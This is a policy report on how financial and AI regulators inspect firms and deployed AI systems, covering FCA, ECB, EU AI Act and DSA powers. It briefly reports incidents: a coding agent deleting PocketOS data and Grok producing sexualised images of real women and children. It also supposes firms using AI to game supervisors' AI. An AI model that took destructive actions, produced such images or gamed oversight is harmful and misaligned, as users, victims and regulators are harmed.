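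Supervision means watching firms continuously, whether or not they have broken a rule, and getting them to correct weaknesses early. An investigation tries to find out whether somebody broke a rule, and can end in a fine. The FCA does both, and its powers become stronger as it moves from supervision to investigation.

### From a letter to a search warrant

Section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA demand information or documents from an authorised firm by written notice. The FCA must reasonably need them for its work, but it doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing. Under the Act, a document includes information recorded in any form, so a notice can cover stored conversations, a system prompt and the history of changes to that prompt. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a false answer commits a crime.

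Under section 166, the FCA can obtain a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The original text of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allowed such a report on any matter on which the regulator could demand information under section 165, so this power needs no suspicion either. It also covers other companies in the firm's group. According to the FCA's *Reports by skilled persons (section 166)*, the regulator can make the firm commission the report or appoint the skilled person itself, and the firm pays in both cases. *How to survive a section 166 review* (Hamblin, 2016) jokes about inexperienced supervisors who send for KPMG when they can't follow what they see at a bank. For AI, this access to expertise may be the power's main attraction, since a regulator with no specialist in language models can hire one at the firm's expense. However,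 a consultancy that hopes for more work from banks has a reason to be lenient, so it matters who chooses it.

Section 166 also requires companies that supply the firm with relevant services to give the skilled person any help he or she reasonably requires, and a court can order them to do so. An AI company that sells a lender access to its model appears to be such a supplier, even though the FCA doesn't authorise it. Enforcing the duty against a company in California would be harder.

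The FCA can appoint investigators under section 167 if it has good reason to look into a firm's business, and under section 168 if circumstances suggest particular offences or breaches. Investigators can require people to attend and answer questions. According to the FCA's guidance, investigators gather evidence about the past to decide whether to punish someone, while a skilled person writing a report can also analyse a problem and recommend how to fix it.

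Section 176 requires a warrant from a magistrate for a search by force. The magistrate can grant one if, for example, a firm has ignored a demand for documents or would probably destroy the documents if it received a demand. A police officer then carries out the search. Supervisors rarely need a warrant, because the FCA's rules require firms to admit its representatives to their premises during reasonable business hours, with or without notice. A firm that refused would risk losing its authorisation.

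The FCA's rules also warn firms that FCA representatives may pose as customers, known as mystery shopping. In 2013 its predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, published results from 231 such visits to investment advisers at six banks and building societies. In 11% of cases the adviser gave unsuitable advice, and in another 15% the adviser hadn't gathered enough information to know whether the advice was suitable. An adviser's file may not show these problems, because it contains only what the adviser wrote down. A supervisor could test a public chatbot in the same way at much lower cost.

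The Act has no equivalent of the EU's detailed rules on querying a model or altering a running system. But the FCA can ask a firm for the results of a test or have a skilled person run one, which may have much the same effect for a system the firm controls.

### Examiners with desks at the bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, assigns teams of examiners to the largest ones all year round. Many of these examiners have been based in the bank's own offices. They read the bank's internal risk reports and can question traders and managers as soon as something looks odd. They can also notice changes that examiners who visited once a year would miss, such as a new model coming into use.

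In January 2012, an investment unit at JPMorgan Chase began using a new model to estimate how much it might lose in a day, and the estimate halved. The bank's inquiry later found that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as its author had intended, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The error didn't cause the unit's losses, which reached at least $6.2 billion, but it helped hide the risk. An examiner would have had to open the spreadsheet to find the mistake, because a written description of the model would have given the intended formula.

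The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. A US Senate inquiry found in 2013 that the bank had told them about repeated breaches of its risk limits and that they had failed to investigate.

Critics say such lapses happen because resident examiners spend every day at a bank, depend on its staff for information and may hope to work there one day, and so come to see things as the bank does. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He interviewed staff and described a culture of deference to banks. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, secretly recorded meetings and said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's handling of conflicts of interest. The New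 York Fed rejected her account and said it had dismissed her for poor performance.

The usual reply is that a distant supervisor would be easier to fool, and some evidence suggests that close attention works. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the supervisors' time, with banks of similar size elsewhere. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and did better in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. However, the study measured how much attention banks got, not whether examiners worked on site.

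Another study supports rotating examiners. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state supervisors who take turns inspecting the same American banks. The federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as the state supervisors. The study found no sign that state supervisors were more lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and they had fewer resources. So supervisors can be lenient without being corrupt, and a new team may notice the leniency. Regulators who place evaluators inside AI companies could rotate them for the same reason.

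### Inspecting a bank's suppliers

Bank supervisors used to oversee technology companies mainly through the banks that were their customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the European financial authorities inspect suppliers they have designated as critical to the financial sector. Inspectors can enter a supplier's offices and operation centres and examine the systems, networks and data behind its services to financial firms. They normally give notice, but can arrive without it in an emergency or if a warning would make the inspection ineffective.

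The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was mainly a developer of AI models. The authorities can impose daily penalties on a supplier that refuses access, but they can only recommend changes to its services. If the supplier ignores their recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. DORA aims to keep services secure and available, so its inspectors have more reason to look for outages and break-ins than for problems in how a model behaves, such as flattering customers.

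The FCA spoke to around 140 firms in 2025 and reported that they struggled to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fitted their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

### Two hundred inspections of banks' risk models

The best-documented inspection of models in use took place in banking and had little to do with AI. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the losses if loans go bad. Riskier loans require more capital. Large banks may calculate the risk with their own models if their supervisor approves, and a model that makes loans look safer lets the bank hold less capital. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors worried that different banks' models produced different estimates for similar risks.

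The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, sent teams to inspect banks' internal models because it considered on-site investigations the most effective way to confirm that a model was adequate. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports 200 of these investigations, carried out from 2017 to 2019 at 65 banks that held more than 85% of the assets of all the banks it supervises directly. Every team made the same standard data requests and used the same checks. ECB staff and experts from a national authority that had not done the on-site work then reviewed each draft report, so that similar faults led to similar findings. This review also made it harder for a national supervisor to be lenient with its own banks.

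The teams made more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. A typical credit model estimates the probability that a borrower will default and the share of the loan that the bank will lose if that happens. In models for consumers and small businesses, 67% of investigations found a severe fault in the default estimate. Of those that reviewed the loss estimate, 95% found a severe fault in it, and all found some problem in how the bank had calculated its losses on past defaults. An inspector can check that calculation only with the bank's records of real loans.

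Some faults concerned how banks used the models. Two-thirds of the banks the ECB questioned about this did not use the models' estimates in some internal processes where supervisors encourage it, such as collecting overdue debts. A bank that uses a model only to calculate its capital has less reason to notice when the model goes wrong.

Supervisors measure a bank's strength by dividing its core capital by its assets, weighted for risk. A bank with €14 billion of core capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 14%. If an inspection shows that the assets are riskier than the model estimated and the total should be €105 billion, the ratio falls to 13.3%. The ECB estimated that its review would raise risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount covered by the models it had examined. The banks' ratios fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

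The €275 billion includes the effect of model changes that banks had asked the ECB to approve. Some findings reflected unclear rules or old national differences in how supervisors had interpreted them. The ECB picked the credit models that mattered most or seemed to perform worst, so its results probably overstate the problems in other credit models. The ECB also wrote the account of the review itself. Even so, it found these problems in models that supervisors had already approved, and it concluded that banks could go on using the models, in some cases only with restrictions.

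The ECB studied model governance with fewer resources, using documents, a questionnaire and short visits. This review of 55 banks identified 639 departures from the ECB's expectations and led to 45 formal findings. We cannot tell how much the longer inspections added, because the two parts of the project covered different subjects. But the division of work makes sense. A supervisor can learn from documents and interviews whether a bank has an independent team to check its models, but has to work through the loan data to find an error in the losses. Almost half of the banks also had missing or incomplete rules for documenting their models, so the documents were often inadequate.

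### Trading algorithms and AI at work

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) was a more recent and lighter British review. Supervisors looked at ten firms that use software to trade on financial markets with their own money. They read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting papers, requested data, and held meetings to follow up particular points. The FCA doesn't mention watching any algorithm trade.

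All ten firms had adequate controls to block dangerous orders before they reached the market. Many kept detailed inventories of what each algorithm was supposed to do, who owned it and who could operate it, a record that any inspector of AI would want. But some compliance staff understood the algorithms too poorly to challenge the traders, and some firms tested their software against too narrow a range of market conditions. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations. At some firms, a few people had to handle a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

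Supervisors can readily learn from meetings that a compliance officer doesn't understand an algorithm, but meetings are a poor way to learn what the algorithm does in a crash. The FCA's follow-up was also modest. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) discloses that the regulator had required two firms to attest to their progress and had made no further data requests since the review.

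The FCA also learns about trading from transaction reports, which firms must submit by the end of the next working day. These reports are usage records in a standard form, so supervisors can compare them across the whole market. No similar reports exist for conversations with a bank's chatbot.

In late 2025 Australia's prudential regulator, APRA (2026), ran a targeted review of how the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises were deploying and governing AI. It concluded that their controls weren't keeping pace. In its letter to the industry, quoted by Charltons Quantum, APRA identified weak monitoring of models after deployment and weak control of changes. Some firms treated AI as "just another technology". Others relied heavily on one supplier for many uses and had gaps in their plans for losing it, according to FinTech Global's *Australian regulator flags AI risks for financial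 firms*. Reuters' *Australia calls for stronger AI risk controls at financial firms* (2026) adds that many firms lacked the technical knowledge to challenge AI risks effectively.

The published findings show that firms were monitoring their AI poorly, but not how often the AI went wrong. A firm with weak monitoring can't supply that figure, so a supervisor would have to sample the firm's records. APRA has the means to insist on access to them. In its letter, signed by Therese McCarthy Hockey, it threatens stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to manage the risks.

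American examiners came closer to measuring how AI affected customers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) examined credit card lenders' use of scoring models, some built with machine learning, to decide who got a card and at what price. *Supervisory Highlights* (CFPB, 2025), as summarised by the law firm Orrick (2025), reported that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse outcomes than white applicants, and that the way lenders had built or applied their models may have contributed.

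A gap of this kind doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that affect repayment. Examiners can learn more by building an alternative model. If it predicts defaults about as well as the lender's model but has a smaller gap between groups, the lender could have avoided part of the disparity. FindKnowDo's *CFPB Highlights Agency Efforts on Fair Lending in 2023* quotes the bureau's plan to explore this method with openly available software. The method requires the lender's data on real applicants, which supervisors can obtain and outside researchers usually can't. This access is only useful if the regulator uses it, and in April 2025 the bureau's new leadership told staff to halve the number of examinations.

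### What firms show the FCA in AI Live Testing

Firms volunteer for the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the second includes Barclays, Experian and UBS. They are testing AI for uses such as making payments through AI agents and detecting money laundering. Each firm first explains its system to the FCA and the FCA's technical partner, Advai, including how the parts fit together, who oversees it and what might go wrong. The FCA and Advai then judge whether the firm's planned tests and monitoring address those risks. Finally, the firm runs the system with real customers and evaluates the results with the FCA.

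The FCA can learn a lot from the scheme about how firms design and monitor AI, and it can suggest a better test before the system reaches many people. However, it relies mainly on the firm's own measurements. Its panel also prefers mature projects from firms willing to work openly, so the scheme provides poor evidence about AI at firms that would rather not engage with the regulator.

The FCA consulted on its AI Live Testing scheme in 2025 and received 67 responses, 15 of them from firms it regulates. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that respondents wanted to keep the scheme separate from supervision. A few firms asked for a "safe harbour", under which those that shared their failures could expect lenient treatment. A firm may well say more about a fault to someone who can't punish the firm for it. But the FCA could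 hardly ignore a test that showed customers were losing money, and its terms for the scheme don't promise to keep testing separate from supervision.

Some respondents suggested that firms should track who gets accepted, refused or flagged, as well as changes in the model, because a model may behave differently in use than in validation. The testing will finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

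### Watching many firms at once

*The Mills Review* (2026), which Sheldon Mills led for the FCA's board, examines AI in consumer finance. It describes today's supervision as largely "episodic, document-based and human-mediated". Firms work out what the rules require, then assemble and submit evidence. Supervisors read it and decide whether to ask further questions. Mills thinks this misses problems that many firms share. If a widely used model changes after an update, each firm may see an effect too small to act on.

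A hypothetical calculation supports him. Suppose 50 lenders use the same model, and an update reduces the share of vulnerable customers who get an offer of help from 60% to 57%. If each lender has 400 relevant conversations before the update and 400 after, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 3.5 percentage points, so no lender could be confident that anything had changed. Pooling all 50 lenders' records would reduce that typical shift to about half a point, making the three-point fall unmistakable.

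Mills recommends that the FCA build an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents sort firms' submissions, test evidence against the rules, draft requests for information and watch outcomes across firms in near real time. Human supervisors would still decide whether to intervene. The agents might detect a rise in complaints or an odd price pattern early enough to prevent some harm. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, likewise argue that reviewing events afterwards becomes an ineffective way to control risk once AI acts without human approval.

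The proposal depends on firms sending timely data in a standard format, and an agent can only spot patterns in the data that format includes. In the example above, the FCA would see the fall only if every lender recorded which customers were vulnerable and whether they got an offer, using the same definitions. If a lender's software failed to identify vulnerable customers, its returns would still look fine, so a supervisor would also need to read some original conversations. Another risk is that firms will use AI to write whatever the supervisor's AI accepts, in which case the supervisor's AI could miss harm to customers.

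The FCA's board has not yet decided which of the recommendations to adopt, and the law firm Slaughter and May asks whether supervisory capacity can keep pace.

### What other AI regulators could borrow

The FCA's strongest advantage is that firms need its permission to operate. It can restrict or withdraw that permission, and it holds named senior managers responsible for their parts of the business. A company that develops AI models usually needs no licence to sell them. Even in finance, the FCA's powers extend only to authorised firms. About 26% of people in Mills's consumer research trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and those tools can influence someone's choice of pension without their makers needing authorisation. A legislature could impose a duty of openness on AI companies without licensing them, but a regulator would then have to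 rely on fines, whereas the FCA can threaten to close the business.

Expertise is harder to copy by law. The ECB could draw on model specialists from many national authorities, and it still needed more than a year to prepare the inspections and nearly three years to complete them. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. An AI regulator that worked at the ECB's pace would finish its report after the models it inspected had been replaced. It could instead use the ECB's standard data requests and second review by outsiders in smaller inspections, repeated after major updates.

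Supervisors can also borrow the ECB's approach to faults that take time to repair. The ECB gave banks deadlines, often of more than a year, and where a fault made a bank's capital requirement too low, it immediately imposed a restriction or a more cautious calculation. If an AI assistant handles long conversations badly, a regulator could require the firm to pass them to staff until it has fixed the problem.

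The largest difference is in what the supervisor can measure. If a bank's model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default within a year, the supervisor can wait a year and count the defaults. There is no comparable count for how tactful an assistant is, or for whether an agent will respect limits that nobody has tested yet.

Loans to large companies rarely default, so banks have few cases to learn from, and 96% of the ECB's investigations of models for such loans found severe faults. The ECB set limits on some of these models, and the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, decided that banks should no longer use their own models to estimate losses on some of these loans. Supervisors had concluded that more inspection would not make up for the missing data. AI regulators may face the same choice over rare and dangerous failures. For some of these failures, limiting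 what a system is allowed to do may be wiser than continuing to try to measure how often it goes wrong.

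## What can AI regulators inspect under the laws now in force?

Most companies that build AI systems, unlike the lender, don't need a licence, so an AI regulator can inspect only what a statute allows. The EU widened inspection powers considerably with Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation mostly simplifies the AI Act and postpones some of its duties, but it also adds Article 75a, which lets the AI Office inspect whole AI systems as well as evaluate the models inside them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and the AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August.

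### What Article 75a allows

The AI Office may inspect remotely or on site. Under *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its officials may enter a company's business premises, examine and copy records on any medium, ask staff for explanations, and record the answers. They may also seal rooms and records during the inspection. Separately, the AI Office may order a company to provide access to an AI system, explain the system, and keep any data and documents needed to judge whether the company complies with the Act.

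These powers clearly cover visits, remote access and usage records, and they also seem to allow undercover testing. Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of the national authorities that check whether products on sale are safe and lawful. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) allows those authorities to acquire samples "under a cover identity" and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do this remotely. An inspector can buy a toy in a shop and take it apart, and the equivalent for a chatbot is presumably to open an ordinary account and ask questions.

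The AI Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, but it may use its powers before opening one, on its own initiative or after a complaint. In this respect it is more like the FCA's supervisors than the FCA's investigators. The Office must tell the company the purpose of an inspection and the possible fines, but inspectors can arrive without warning because only the national authority where the company or its legal representative is based must be informed beforehand.

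The Act does not define "access" to an AI system. For models, the Commission's implementing regulation mentions weights, hosting infrastructure and the system state, but no comparable list exists for systems. A provider might offer a test account and a demonstration, while the AI Office wants the system prompt, the filter settings and the exact text that reaches the model. The Office has a good argument for the broader reading, since a test account gives it little more than any customer has. The provider could reply that the Act requires powers to be proportionate, and that an inspector doesn't need the filter settings to check whether a chatbot identifies itself as a machine.

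### Premises, judges and daily penalties

Officials may enter only premises in the EU, and only those of the company under inspection. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so an inspector at a developer's European office may meet lawyers and sales staff but few of the engineers who know how the filters work. The article puts no such limit on remote inspection or orders for access, so those powers are likely to be more useful against a company in San Francisco.

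If national law requires a judge's permission for an on-site inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The Office may also apply in advance as a precaution. The judge checks that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects a breach and how serious it would be. The judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the decision to inspect was lawful. If someone obstructs the inspectors, the national authority must help them, with the police if appropriate.

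None of this helps if a company abroad refuses remote access. The AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of refusal, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day. A very large developer could afford that for some time, but it also risks an ordinary fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €300 million in this example. The Office can ultimately restrict a system or order its withdrawal from the European market.

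### Which systems the AI Office covers

The European Commission's *Article 75* sets out two kinds of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. One is any system built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app are clear examples. The other is any system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

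The first group has exceptions, mostly where a specialised authority already exists. The AI Office does not cover AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. It also does not cover systems for running critical infrastructure or for the administration of justice, or certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Even if a bank trained its own general-purpose model and used it to score loan applicants, its financial supervisor would inspect the scoring system.

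The lender's assistant falls outside both groups because the lender built it on another company's model. If the lender were in the EU, a national authority would be responsible for the assistant. If the lender had instead bought ChatGPT for its staff, the AI Office could inspect OpenAI but not the lender, because it can inspect a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. Its inspectors would therefore have no right to ask the lender's specialists how they handle difficult cases.

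If all the companies involved in the PocketOS deletion had been subject to EU law, the AI Office could have evaluated Anthropic's model. Cursor, the coding agent that a different company built on that model, would have fallen under a national authority, and so would PocketOS as its user. Railway, the hosting company, was neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent. If PocketOS had used Anthropic's own coding agent instead, the AI Office would have been responsible for the agent but still not for PocketOS. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division of authority and could delay intervention.

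The Act lets the authorities help one another. A national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Thirty days may be reasonable for studying a persistent weakness in a model, but a fault like Grok's obsolete instructions, which lasted 16 hours, could end long before the Office has to say whether it will act.

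### National inspectors and trials on real people

National authorities have the same basic powers of entry and undercover testing as the AI Office, and can inspect on site without notice. They may use any document or statement as evidence, whatever its format. They could inspect more of the lender's business than the AI Office could, because the Act lets them inspect deployers. For high-risk systems directly connected with financial services, the European Commission's text of Article 74 makes the financial supervisor the responsible authority. An inspector who already knows how the lender treats borrowers could then also examine its AI.

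The Act has specific rules for real-world trials, in which a provider tests a high-risk system on people before putting it on the market. It generally exempts research and testing before release, but the text of Article 2 reproduced by ETO excludes real-world trials from that exemption. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* shows that countries must let their authorities inspect these trials without notice, remotely or on site, and check how the provider conducts them. Under *Article 76* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an authority can require changes to a trial, suspend it or end it after a serious incident or if the provider breaks the conditions.

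A trial is a good time to inspect because real people are using the system and the provider can still change it before release. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. However, participants normally give informed consent, so they know they are in a trial and may watch the system more closely than ordinary customers would. They can also withdraw and have their personal data deleted, which may remove conversations an inspector would have wanted to read.

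### What is there to inspect before December 2027?

Inspectors need rules to check systems against, and most of the AI Act's detailed rules for deployed systems cover those it classifies as high-risk, including systems for hiring and for judging whether people can repay a loan. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The stated reason was that the technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready.

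The postponed chapter contains the duties most relevant to live inspection. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Deployers will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems. The systems will have to log events automatically, and providers and deployers will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Until these duties apply, inspectors may have the power to copy usage records that the AI Act does not require a company to create. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but the order cannot recover conversations the company has already deleted.

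The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same postponed chapter. Their postponement probably also weakens the authorities' right to training data, because that right applies to high-risk systems and a provider could argue that no system formally has this status yet. When the new duties take effect in December 2027, a system already on the market will generally stay outside them until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act leaves open whether replacing the model behind an unchanged interface would count as a significant design change. It should, given how much a new model can alter a system's behaviour.

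Three sets of rules under the EU AI Act are now enforceable, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The first requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI and requires labels on AI-made content, though providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The second bans certain practices, such as harmfully exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The third sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office can evaluate a model to check that its developer complies.

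These rules give an inspector little to check in the lender's case. A national authority could check whether the assistant says it is a machine and whether it exploits borrowers' financial distress. The ban might cover such exploitation if it seriously distorted borrowers' decisions and caused significant harm, but it probably wouldn't cover an assistant that stops offering help late in a long conversation. Debt collection isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the assistant would be high-risk only if it also judged how much customers can afford to borrow. The Act would therefore let an authority inspect the lender's systems, but it wouldn't make the fault unlawful.

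The result is similar for the PocketOS deletion, because a general coding agent is not normally high-risk. The Act has no general rule that systems must do what their developers, operators or users intended. Inspectors may come across alignment-relevant failures while checking something else, as the Garante did with Foodinho's forgotten rating. But the Act requires them to use their powers in proportion to the subject of the inspection, so they can't search freely for unexpected behaviour.

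Live inspection has a clearer role under a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending its system for this purpose, if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, mention safeguards in several layers of a system, including training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse by users.

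Documents could list those safeguards, and a test of the model alone could measure how often it refuses, but neither could show whether the whole system reliably stops people from making the images. An inspector would have to test the finished product and then check its logs for what real users had produced. Such tests are legally difficult because generating child abuse material is normally a crime. According to the recitals, the ban does not prevent legitimate testing of a system's compliance, but the tester still needs a defence under national law.

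### Platform law and the Grok images

Around the start of 2026, people asked Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly on X. The AI Office could not yet enforce the AI Act, so the European Commission relied on an older law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which is the EU's law on online platforms. As Peers (2026) explains, the Commission enforces the DSA's strictest rules, which apply to services that 10% of the EU population visit each month.

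The DSA's inspection powers resemble those in Article 75a but are in some ways more specific. Under Article 69, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, inspectors can question key personnel and require explanations of a platform's organisation, IT system, algorithms, data handling and business conduct. Article 72, in Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025), lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms and require a platform to retain documents. Inspectors can use these powers to ask how Grok makes an image and also how X's recommendation system spreads it, a part of the harm that an inspection of Grok alone would miss.

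On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to the platform. The retention order was a sensible first step, because X could change Grok within hours. Anyone could see the images on the public site, but the Commission needed internal records to find out which risks X had foreseen and what safeguards it had at the time. The case could still take years. The Commission opened its first DSA case against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

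In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. Section 100 of that Act gives Ofcom an unusually direct power of live inspection: it can require a company to let it watch remotely, in real time, how the company's systems and algorithms operate, and see the results of tests or demonstrations that Ofcom has required. The company clearly has to show the running system, whereas the AI Act's term "access" leaves that open. But the company would still know about a demonstration in advance, so Ofcom would need to choose the test cases itself.

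The British Act also doesn't cover every chatbot. It regulates only search services, pornography sites and services where users encounter one another's content. Ofcom said in February that it could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. The AI Office can now cover both under the AI Act, because Grok on X is part of a very large platform and the separate app comes from the company that made the model.

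The French authorities went further than either regulator did at first. On 3 February the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit searched X's offices in the city, with support from the EU police agency Europol. The criminal investigation had begun a year earlier over X's algorithms and later expanded to include Holocaust denial by Grok and sexual deepfakes. The search relied on criminal law, so it does not show how inspections under the AI Act or the DSA would work. A police search can secure emails and computers before anyone destroys evidence, which might reveal what managers knew. It is less useful for finding out how often a model produces illegal images, particularly when the model runs on computers in another country.

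For AI built into a platform, such as Grok on X, the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 make the platform's own risk assessments and audits under the DSA the starting point for an inspection under the AI Act. The Commission enforces both laws, but the recitals say that it may use information gathered under one to enforce the other only if the company agrees. An inspector checking Grok's filters might discover that X's recommendation system was promoting illegal images to more people, and be unable to give the evidence to colleagues working on the DSA without the company's consent. This limit protects companies from open-ended searches, though it could force the Commission to gather the same evidence twice.

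### American state laws

No federal law in the United States gives an AI regulator general powers like those in Article 75a, so the states have written their own rules for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties and could seek internal records through the courts. The law does not create an inspectorate that can enter a company or test its deployed systems.

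New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the law's main duties as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty gives officials access to a running system. A regulator may learn from an incident report that something went wrong in real use, but only after the developer has noticed it and decided that it meets the legal definition.

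Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to allowing inspection. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Once the audits start in 2028, an outside auditor could check a developer's claims against its systems and staff, but the audit requirement does not itself give the state power to inspect. How much the audits reveal will depend largely on whether auditors test deployed products or mainly check that the developer followed its published framework. All three laws are aimed at companies that build the most capable models, so they would not let anyone inspect the lender.

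### Thirty-six people

Even the AI Office's broad powers are of limited use without staff to exercise them, and reports of its staffing differ. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models at 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites an official answer to the European Parliament that put more than 40 people in the AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that this unit and the one for regulation and compliance together employed 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. On the eve of enforcement, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported an expansion of 38 people.

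The team is small by any of these counts. The AI Office's two units have about as many people as the OCC had examiners at JPMorgan alone. They must cover all the general-purpose models on the European market and the systems that the models' developers build on them, as well as write guidance and answer complaints. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the Office as a whole. If a thorough inspection occupied six specialists for two months, a 36-person unit could complete 36 a year by doing nothing else, and 18 if other work took up half its time.

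The AI Office may recover the full cost of its work from companies, including staff and equipment, but only in cases of non-compliance. This is fairer to compliant firms than the British system, in which a firm pays for a skilled person's report whatever the result. But it is a poor way to fund a permanent inspectorate, because the Office must hire experts before it knows whether it will find a breach, and a company may dispute the finding for years. Relying on recovered costs could also give the Office a financial reason to find fault. Fines go to the EU's general budget, so they don't directly pay for more inspectors either. The amended Act promises the Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process.

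Outside experts can help sooner. Article 75a lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors, and borrow investigators from national authorities that agree. The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 experts. A specialist in voice interfaces or medical chatbots might be needed for only one inspection, so a permanent hire would make little sense. However, Lawfare notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Staff at the AI Office also have to decide what to ask outside experts and recognize weak answers.

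National authorities could share the work, but they have staffing problems too. The Commission says effective enforcement depends on countries properly designating and funding these authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that even well-run occasional checks are poorly suited to AI agents, because agents act continuously and can adapt. For example, an inspection of the lender in March may reveal little about its agent if the agent's tools and permissions change in April.

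With so few people, the AI Office would probably do better to combine simple checks of many systems with deep inspections of a few. One specialist with ordinary accounts could test a dozen public chatbots for the same fault in a week. The Office could then order remote access to the two or three that did worst and read their usage records. It could also inspect a few others at random, so that a company whose chatbot passed the simple test would still have reason to expect an inspection.

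## Can outsiders inspect AI used inside the companies that build it?

The AI Office can test ChatGPT from an ordinary account, but not a model that only OpenAI's staff can use. AI companies use some of their most capable models for their own coding and research before releasing them, and never release others. Using a model inside the company that developed it is called internal deployment.

### Why internal use is hard to see

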